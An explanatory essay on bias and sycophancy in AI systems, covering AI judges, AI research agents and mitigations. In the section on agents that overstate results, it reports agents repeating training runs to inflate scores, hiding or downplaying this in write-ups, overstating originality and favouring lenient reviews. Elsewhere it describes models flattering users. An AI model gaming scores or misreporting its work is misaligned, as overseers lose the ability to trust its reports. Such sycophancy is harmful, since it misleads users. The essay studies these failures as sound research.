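Rival arguments should limit the effect of any one persuader, and the conspiracy experiments give some idea of how much. After GPT-4o with its safeguards removed had raised belief in a theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it started. But the researchers had told people that the first conversation misled them. An opposing campaign could make the same claim but would find it harder to prove. Rival arguments also work less well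 if one side has a much better model, or if most people get their answers from models that share the same slant.

Bias in an AI summary of public comments is harder to correct through debate, because readers can't argue about comments they never see. Such a summary can sway a decision by misleading only the few officials who rely on it, whereas a biased chatbot would have to persuade voters one at a time. Commenters are most likely to notice what is missing, so an agency could show them the draft and ask for objections, as the Habermas Machine does with its group statements.

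## What do these biases mean for alignment research?

Alignment researchers work on making AI systems act as people intend. They design training methods, test whether models are honest, look inside them for signs of hidden goals, and try to work out what goals a model should have. Few people do this work, but developers rely on it to decide whether a model is safe to release, so a mistake can affect everyone who uses that model.

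Bias can enter through the people who rate answers during training, the AI judges that grade experiments, and the AI agents that carry out research. Agents are taking on more of the work. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

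These figures cover AI research in general, and OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. But alignment work is unlikely to be an exception. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that an automated AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028, could also do safety and alignment research. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

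### What human raters pass on

RLHF is an alignment method, but it also strengthens raters' preference for agreement and confidence. If a developer then uses the resulting model to grade answers or write training examples for its successor, the preference can carry over without any new human ratings.

Raters' preferences can also mislead researchers about whether a new training method works. Suppose two methods produce equally good answers, but method A's answer is longer in 80% of pairs. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, A will win 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of comparisons. Over 1,000 comparisons, chance alone would rarely produce that result, so A would look like a real improvement, and collecting more ratings would make researchers more confident in this false conclusion.

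A model trained for approval may also mislead a researcher who uses it as an assistant. Someone who asks whether her results support her hypothesis has probably revealed which answer she hopes for. Xiao and Yu's search experiment showed that the risk varies between models.

### Judges that see earlier scores

Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use an AI judge, a model that scores or compares outputs. Some systems send an answer back for revision until the judge passes it, and the old scores may stay in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those old scores affect the next one.

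GPT-5.2 wrote 20 competent but unexceptional texts: five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five factual answers. Eight judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the marking guide. In another, it also said that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which was really a random number below 4. The table shows how these extra details changed the results.

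| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave reliably lower scores, although the drop was tiny for Llama-3.3-70B. The changes in pass rate for the last two models could be due to chance.

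It is debatable whether this is anchoring. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave about the same score whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, which suggests it was responding to the earlier failure rather than the number. But on one of the summaries, each extra point in the earlier score raised its new score by about 0.27.

A judge could also reasonably treat a low earlier score as a hint that the text is poor, but researchers may then mistake the second score for an independent check. All the earlier scores were failing ones, so the study doesn't show whether a high score would push judges upwards, which would be the more dangerous error in safety testing.

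Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories according to whether they complied with the rules. An older model had labelled 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these mistakes without seeing the old labels, but only 25 when it saw them. When the researchers showed it false labels for the other 219 messages, which the older model had labelled correctly, its accuracy on them fell from 76% to 68%.

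A safety team could have the same problem if one model screens transcripts for dangerous behaviour and a second model reviews the verdicts. The second model will catch fewer of the first one's mistakes if it can see what the first one decided.

### Judges that know what to look for

A hint in the prompt can also make a model seem better at finding errors than it is. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, six models looked for errors in 123 short passages, each containing three to seven. Some prompts gave an error count that was two too high, and others gave one that was two too low. The GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when given the higher count than when given the lower one, nearly matching the difference of four between the counts. The number of errors the two Gemini models reported hardly changed.

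Telling the models how many errors there were raised their average score by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the score depended only on how many errors they reported, but by only 0.04 when it depended on making the right corrections. Without a hint, GPT-4o found one of the four errors in one passage. When the prompt said there were six, it reported the same one and made up five more.

The models may have been following an instruction rather than anchoring on a number, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Either way, a researcher who asks a model for the three places where a transcript shows deception may get three even if there are none.

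### Judges that grade their own work

Researchers have also worried that a model used as a judge will favour its own answers. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often distinguish their own summaries from those of people and other models. When the researchers trained models to get better at this, the models' preference for their own summaries also grew. This would matter for alignment if a developer used a model to judge the safety of its own behaviour or that of a close copy.

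Later evidence suggests that recognition isn't the main cause. Żatuchin found that models favour their own text little, if at all, over other models' text, and Wataoka and colleagues' work suggests that predictability matters more. Using a different model as the judge may therefore help less than it seems, because the same text is often predictable to models from different companies.

A judge may also favour models that are related to it. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite Li and colleagues on "preference leakage", in which a judge prefers the answers of a model trained on the judge's own output. They also cite a study by Germani and Spitale in which agreement dropped from 95% to 15% when the same text was attributed to a different source. Removing model names from a comparison is therefore sensible, but a judge may still favour a familiar style.

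### Agents that overstate their results

The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method has a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen this method, and each got 3,000 hours of computing time and no internet access. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Sol's method achieved at most 35% of the human method's improvement, and only 15% after allowing for the slower training of Sol's method. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

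Both agents made their results look better than this by repeating almost identical training runs. If a method has no effect and its score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the true average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also overstated how original the methods were.

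The transcripts show that both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They couldn't tell how much of it was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The errors all made the work look better, and the researchers had to check every result themselves.

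Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a different problem. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

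The reviewers rejected both, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had started with sensible ideas. But they dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the failures as findings. In the second project, for example, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "huge leap".

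The agents also gave too much weight to praise. They had access to several AI reviewing tools. The most lenient recommended accepting early drafts, while the others were much more critical. In their final reports, both agents cited the favourable review as important.

Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them. The results may differ because Epoch's agents were trying to raise a score, while these agents had to satisfy reviewers. Behaviour was far worse in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, cited in *Into the Unknown* (2026), where roughly 80% of the research tasks given to coding agents ended with made-up or invalid results.

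Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a shorter account of the project, acknowledges that members of the team are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon improve itself, which could have influenced their work. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the result doesn't depend on a single model.

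### Why hard-to-check work is the main worry

A biased result does little harm if a reviewer catches it. Suppose agents do 46 of 100 tasks correctly, as in OpenAI's October estimate, and their work on the other 54 looks finished but is wrong. A reviewer who catches 99% of the bad work will accept about 47 results, of which roughly 1% are wrong. A reviewer who catches only half of it will accept 73 results, of which 27, or 37%, are wrong. The real share of wrong results would probably be lower, because some failures are obvious.

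Training can make this worse. If developers reward agents for work that reviewers accept, and reviewers can't tell good work from work that is only convincing, agents will get as much reward for being convincing as for being right.

Computer-checked proofs largely avoid this problem. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the previous ones. Confidence, length and flattery don't affect the result. But the program can't check whether the theorem states what people need it to state, so a person has to. For example, a proof that an agent never sends a message without approval is worth little if the definition of "approval" allows the agent to approve its own messages.

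Answers to questions about goals and values are much harder to check. For example, should an AI do what a person asks for now, or what that person would want after thinking longer? Experts disagree, and no experiment can settle it. A model that gave each researcher the answer she already favoured might never make a mistake she could identify.

Much of alignment research falls between these extremes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that alignment research includes many "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed.

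One such task is deciding what a safety test shows. Researchers can't test a powerful model by putting it in a position to do serious harm, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on models they have trained to misbehave. They then have to judge how much the results reveal about the real situation. Bowkis and colleagues think agents could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment even if none of them was trying to sabotage the work.

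The judging experiment only slightly supports this argument. An earlier score lowered judges' scores by 0.05 on code reviews, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 on the other kinds of text. Code may be easier to check than creative writing, but judges' scores fell the most on factual answers, which are also fairly easy to check.

### Should people delegate the conceptual work?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has long argued that AI could be much worse at philosophy and long-term strategy than at other subjects. Training needs either huge amounts of data or feedback that is quick and easy to get, and Dai points out that these fields offer neither. People also don't understand what makes philosophical reasoning good, so it is hard to teach or test.

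Dai warns that AI could even slow these fields down, because it is good at coming up with plausible ideas. If an agent writes twenty plausible but mistaken arguments about what an AI should value, and a philosopher needs a day to find the flaw in each, rejecting them all will take her a working month. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai also discussed "illegible problems", crucial issues that almost nobody has noticed. Human ratings are unlikely to teach a model to raise such issues, since most raters won't see why they matter.

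The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he argues that people have "a real shot" at doing so if they begin with research that experiments or formal methods can check. They could then use the results to help automate the conceptual work. For example, AI agents might first develop better tests of whether a model is honest, and researchers could then rely more on answers about values from models that pass those tests.

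Carlsmith agrees that alignment may need a lot of conceptual research. But in *Building AIs that do human like philosophy*, he rejects the idea that people must build an AI with exactly the right values, one they would trust to rule the universe, which would make the task seem impossibly demanding. If an AI's values only have to be good enough for it to work safely under human supervision, some errors in the philosophy may be tolerable.

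Carlsmith's plan is weakest where it moves from work that researchers can check to work they can't. A model might report experiments honestly because researchers catch it when it doesn't, but still slant its arguments about ethics. Its good record on experiments would then give people false confidence in its ethical arguments.

A reader's comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that developers can use objective results such as revenue to measure whether AI is becoming more capable, but have to rely on fallible human judgement to decide whether it is aligned. They can also usually try again after a failed attempt to make AI more capable, while a serious alignment failure might be permanent. If agents take over both capabilities and alignment research, AI's capabilities might therefore grow faster than people learn to make it safe, however much effort goes into alignment.

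### Can AI find errors that people miss?

People's own checking is far from perfect, so AI doesn't have to be unbiased to improve on it. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

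AI reviewers also noticed many of the faults in the agents' two papers. A human expert complained that the personality traits in one study appeared hand-picked, and the agent's own AI reviewer had used the same word. But the agents treated serious criticisms like minor ones, and usually added a caveat to the paper instead of changing the research. A person might have made better use of the same reviews.

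However, the AI reviewers may reject every paper regardless of quality. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. That was correct for these papers, but nobody tested it on a good one.

On the marketing messages, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the older model's 222 mistakes but misjudged 52 of the 219 messages that the older model had got right. Replacing all the old labels with GPT-4.1's would therefore have reduced the number of correct labels from 219 to 215.

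GPT-4.1 would have been more useful for choosing what a person should check. It disagreed with the older model on 128 messages, and the older model was wrong about 76 of those. A person who checked only these 128 could have fixed about a third of all the mistakes. When GPT-4.1 could see the older model's labels, it disagreed with only 41 of the wrong ones, so a person checking its disagreements would have found far fewer mistakes. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4.1, but they will also be checking the work of more capable agents.

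### How to tell whether research is being steered wrong

These studies show that the tools of alignment research can be biased, but not that bias has led alignment researchers to a false conclusion. Evidence of that would be mistakes in AI-assisted research that lean in one direction, such as towards what the researcher hoped to find. Finding mistakes alone wouldn't be enough, since all research contains them.

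To test for this, researchers could give the same data to many agents, telling half that their supervisor expects a safety method to work and the other half that she expects it to fail. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second concluded that the method works, the supervisor's expectation would have changed the conclusion in a net 30% of cases. The supervisors could then review the agents' reports, which would show whether people correct the slant or accept it. Unpublished studies like those Kirgis and colleagues used would suit this experiment well, because they already have results that the agents can't look up.

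An experimenter could test how well reviewers check safety reports by hiding a known flaw in one and comparing how often they find it with and without an AI's help. Some reports should have no flaw, so that a reviewer who objects to everything doesn't get a good score.

Developers could also record their real safety assessments. Before each release, they would estimate how likely particular kinds of misbehaviour are, and later compare these estimates with what happened. If they gave each of 50 problems a 10% chance, about five should occur. Fifteen would suggest that the assessments were too favourable, though this evidence would be weaker if the problems shared a cause. Comparing assessments made with and without AI would help show whether the AI had made them too favourable. This method works only for problems that people can detect and survive, and it can't test claims about what an AI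 ought to value.

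## What reduces these biases and their effects?

There are already several ways to limit the damage biased AI does, though better tests would show where it does the most. The easiest is to change the prompt, which any user can do. Developers can also alter the model or design products that make people think before they accept an answer, and outsiders can put pressure on developers.

### Instructions in the prompt

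Kraishan added a line to the anchoring tests that told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five test items and in five of the seven models. Five items are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.057), and the average anchoring score fell by only 0.015, from about 0.163. With that reduction, an irrelevant 87% that had raised a manager's budget from 40% to 56% would still raise it to about 54.5%.

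In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. On three questions about risky choices, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it described, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points.

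The researchers blame information overload, but describing a mistake may also make a model more likely to make it. A chatbot user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) complained that a model told not to do something picks up only the thing it should avoid. Bini's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Instructions work much better against some biases than others. In the CogBias tests, Huang and colleagues found that debiasing prompts made three models far less likely to favour whichever option came first. The prompts raised a score for ignoring position by 40.5 points out of 100. But on judgement tasks such as anchoring, they lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. This may be because a model can ignore the order of a list fairly easily, but to correct for an anchor it needs some idea of what it would have answered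 without one.

Averaging several guesses from the same person can be more accurate than a single guess, so Jhang asked models for five estimates with weights. The effects varied by model. In one test, the prompt revealed that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the answer should have been close to 100%. Asking for five estimates raised the average error by 10.7 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but lowered it by 4.2 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anchoring fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b.

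In a later experiment, Jhang found that asking for weights raised errors by 2 to 4 points, while using the weights instead of a plain average changed errors by less than 0.1 points. A short prompt that broke the calculation into steps worked better. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for several answers makes creative writing more varied, but that doesn't mean it's a good way to answer a question with one right answer.

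### Hiding what the model should ignore

When a model is told to ignore information, that information is still in its prompt. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared such instructions with removing the information. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning, with an account from each side. Every prompt contained both accounts, and they swapped which one was labeled "my side".

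GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the user. On average, labelling an account as the user's raised the log-odds that the model would side with it by 9.3, enough to turn a 1% chance into a 99% chance. When told not to be sycophantic, the model overcorrected and favoured the other person by 5.9, enough to turn a 95% chance into a 5% chance. Qwen2.5-7B strongly favoured the user whatever instruction it was given.

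Christian and Mazor then gave a fresh copy of each model the same dispute, with random letters in place of "my" and "their", and showed the copy's verdict to the original model. GPT-4.1 followed this blind verdict in 79% of cases and Qwen in 85%. This left much less sycophancy than any of the instructions had. Some remained, partly because GPT-4.1 accepted verdicts in the user's favour more often than verdicts against the user (83% compared with 76%).

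The method needs extra computation and makes the user wait longer. When models could choose whether to consult a copy of themselves about a dispute, they rarely did, and when they did, they often left out information the copy needed. A developer would therefore have to build the step into the product. Users can do something similar by opening a new chat and referring to both people by letters, but their account of the dispute may still be one-sided.

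It is harder to withhold information about a user from a chatbot that remembers them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) suggests letting people control how much a chatbot personalises its answers. It also cautions that removing all sycophancy could take away some of the personalisation and empathy that users value.

Some users have found workarounds, such as asking for a food's benefits and drawbacks without hinting at the answer they expect, or asking "What am I overlooking?" These are anecdotes, but they fit Adas and colleagues' finding that models tend to side with whichever view they have to find reasons for.

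Models may also agree with users less if they have a better source than the user's opinion. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that grounding, which usually means supplying reliable reference material, reduced sycophancy on medical questions in both single prompts and longer conversations. Grounding also narrowed the gap between topics, but models still gave in on 16.6% of questions about epidemiology and risk factors, compared with 1.8 to 5.5% in other categories.

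### Changing the model itself

Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce bias inside two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, with a method called activation steering. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut, and recorded the model's internal activity for each. The average difference gives a direction, v, associated with the bias. While the model answers new questions, the researchers change its activity h at one layer to

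h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the push.

Steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32%. Llama's average score on 25 tests of other abilities fell by less than one point. Qwen's fell by 19 points when the researchers steered it against judgement biases and by 10.8 when they steered it against biases in processing information, such as sensitivity to the order of two products. It fell by about a point or less when they steered Qwen against stereotypes or a preference for the first option.

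However, pushing the activity in a learned direction worked only 1.6% better than pushing it in a random one. Directions learned from one family of biases also worked about as well on the others. The researchers conclude that the directions capture something broad about bias. A strong push may instead make a model respond less to its whole prompt, including the misleading part. That would help explain Qwen's losses, though not why Llama lost so little. The researchers also tried 93 combinations of strength and layer on 100 questions per family, so the best settings may do less well on new questions.

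Steering a model requires access to its internals, which ordinary users of Claude or GPT lack. The developers of these models can also change the training. Huang and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues that reduced sycophancy with synthetic training data. Shapira and colleagues derived a penalty for agreement, but it still needs to be tested in full training.

### Making people think first

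Having an AI explain its answers often fails to help people check them. According to research reviewed in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone.

A display of the AI's confidence takes less time to read, but it helps only if the AI's more confident answers are more often correct. Zonca's participants gave more weight to confident advisers even when those advisers were no more accurate.

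Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance more dependably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. Designs like this, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, don't always work. In a study where 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, three such designs failed, especially among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

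Having people answer before they see the AI's answer may also solve only part of the problem. Participants in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment still picked up the AI's bias when they answered first, and those in Zonca's experiment made too little use of good advice. So this design probably helps most when the AI is often wrong and people use it only occasionally.

The extra step takes time on every decision, including those where the AI is right. Suppose it takes 30 seconds, the AI is wrong once in 20 decisions, and the step catches half of the errors. Catching one error then takes 20 minutes, which is worthwhile for a medical diagnosis but not for a restaurant booking.

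*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which asking people why an AI's suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, paying people for accuracy and giving them feedback also made them reject more wrong answers, but people who use chatbots at home are rarely paid to check the answers.

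### A coach or a crutch?

An AI can also ask questions instead of giving answers. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this helps people spot fake news by themselves. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, before judging new items alone.

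The chatbot raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points while they used it. But when they worked without it at the end of each session, their accuracy fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they had any help that day, fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance. The study therefore shows no sign that people learned to detect fakes, but its evidence that they lost the skill is weak. It had no comparison group without AI, so boredom or tiredness could explain the decline.

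The MIT News article *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports the researchers' view that an AI can act "as a coach, versus as a crutch", depending on how it talks to people. The researchers used a language model to label the chatbot's tactics in each conversation. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fakes during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) but better alone afterwards (0.29). Challenging people didn't always help. When the chatbot played devil's advocate, accuracy tended to be much lower during the conversation (−0.56), and when it asked people how confident they were, accuracy tended to be lower afterwards (−0.42).

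These correlations don't show that the questions taught people anything, because the researchers didn't assign the tactics at random. Guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with accuracy at the start of sessions. The researchers take this as a sign of learning between sessions, but people who were already good at the task may have had conversations with more questions. The later benefit was also only just significant (p = 0.047), in an analysis that covered up to 21 tactics.

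The school trial by Bastani and colleagues supports the idea of a coach more strongly, because it compared two kinds of tutor directly. However, Liu and colleagues note that the better design only partly reduced the harm. Danry told MIT News that the choice between telling and asking is "very much a trade-off between speed and effort". A student may accept a slower answer to learn, but someone checking a headline may just want to know whether it is true.

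### What developers promise and what models do

The largest developers have published rules on some of these problems. In earlier versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI told them not to flatter users or always agree with them. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, and another is human agency. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to avoid flattery, to be honest even when the truth is unwelcome, and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude.

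Such documents describe what developers want, so researchers must test whether the models comply. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions with no right answer, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow. Each model could reply only "yes" or "no". Parikh asked about both options, so a model's preference for one of them cancels out. The table shows the average percentage of "yes" answers.

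| Neutral question | Neutral | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Willow the better choice?" | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| The same, after naming both options | 31 | 29 | 59 |
| "Should I go with Willow?" | 71 | 54 | 75 |

Apparent progress against sycophancy can depend on how the user words the question. Adding "right?" made older models slightly more likely to agree (+4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and +7 for Claude 3 Haiku) and newer ones much less likely (−28 for GPT-6.1 Sol and −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5). But when the user wrote "I've settled on Willow. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average and in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement fell by 28 points after "right?" and rose by 48 after "I've settled on".

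The newer models may therefore have become less likely to agree with a particular phrasing without becoming more independent of the user. Parikh can't say what caused the change, and a model that answers "no" might also be declining to choose. It also isn't obviously wrong to support someone who has already picked a name for a cat. But users who sound unsure probably need an independent opinion the most, and almost every model agreed more readily with "maybe?" than with "right?".

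### When users prefer the answers that mislead them

Companies have a commercial reason not to remove sycophancy completely. Cheng and colleagues found that people rate approving chatbots more highly and are more willing to use them again. A company that trains on users' ratings, or measures success by how many users return, will therefore tend to reward agreement.

Small differences in monthly user retention compound. If 80% of an honest chatbot's users return each month and 85% of an agreeable one's do, then after a year the honest chatbot has kept 7% of its original users and the agreeable one 14%.

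Users don't enjoy every kind of flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people viewed obsequious chatbots negatively, excited ones positively, and uncritically agreeable ones neutrally. Complaints from users may therefore push companies to remove gushing praise but leave the uncritical agreement, which is more likely to mislead. Customers who can check the results have more reason to want accuracy. A company that uses AI to review software, for example, loses money if the AI approves faulty code.

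### A public registry of biases

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that outside pressure could change these incentives. They propose a public registry in which independent auditors would record each model's biases, including cognitive biases as well as social prejudice. The auditors would use the same tests for every model, so people could compare models and see whether new versions were better or worse.

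The researchers also want the results to have consequences, and they borrow ideas from other industries. Regulators could set minimum standards that rise over time, as they do for the energy use of refrigerators, or keep heavily biased models out of high-stakes work. They could also tax developers based on how biased and widely used a model is, or make them share liability for the harm. The researchers have not tested any of these proposals and concede that they may be inadequate. One of the researchers owns shares in a company that works to debias machine learning, though they don't expect the company to profit from the commentary.

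It would be hard to base a tax or a standard on a single score, because Parikh found that adding "right?" raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement by 4 points with one neutral question and by 29 with another. Developers could also train their models to pass a fixed set of public tests, so auditors would need to keep changing the wording. Auditors would also have to record the direction of each bias, because a test for only the human framing effect would have missed the opposite effect that Kraishan found in all seven models.

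Marin-Llobet and colleagues also ask developers to give auditors saved copies of models from different stages of training. Parikh used published copies of this kind from four open models and found that the tendency to agree more with "maybe?" than with "right?" was absent after pretraining and present after post-training. None of the four had learned to resist "right?", so the newest commercial models probably went through some training that these models lacked. Outside researchers can't find out what that training was without similar access to the commercial models.
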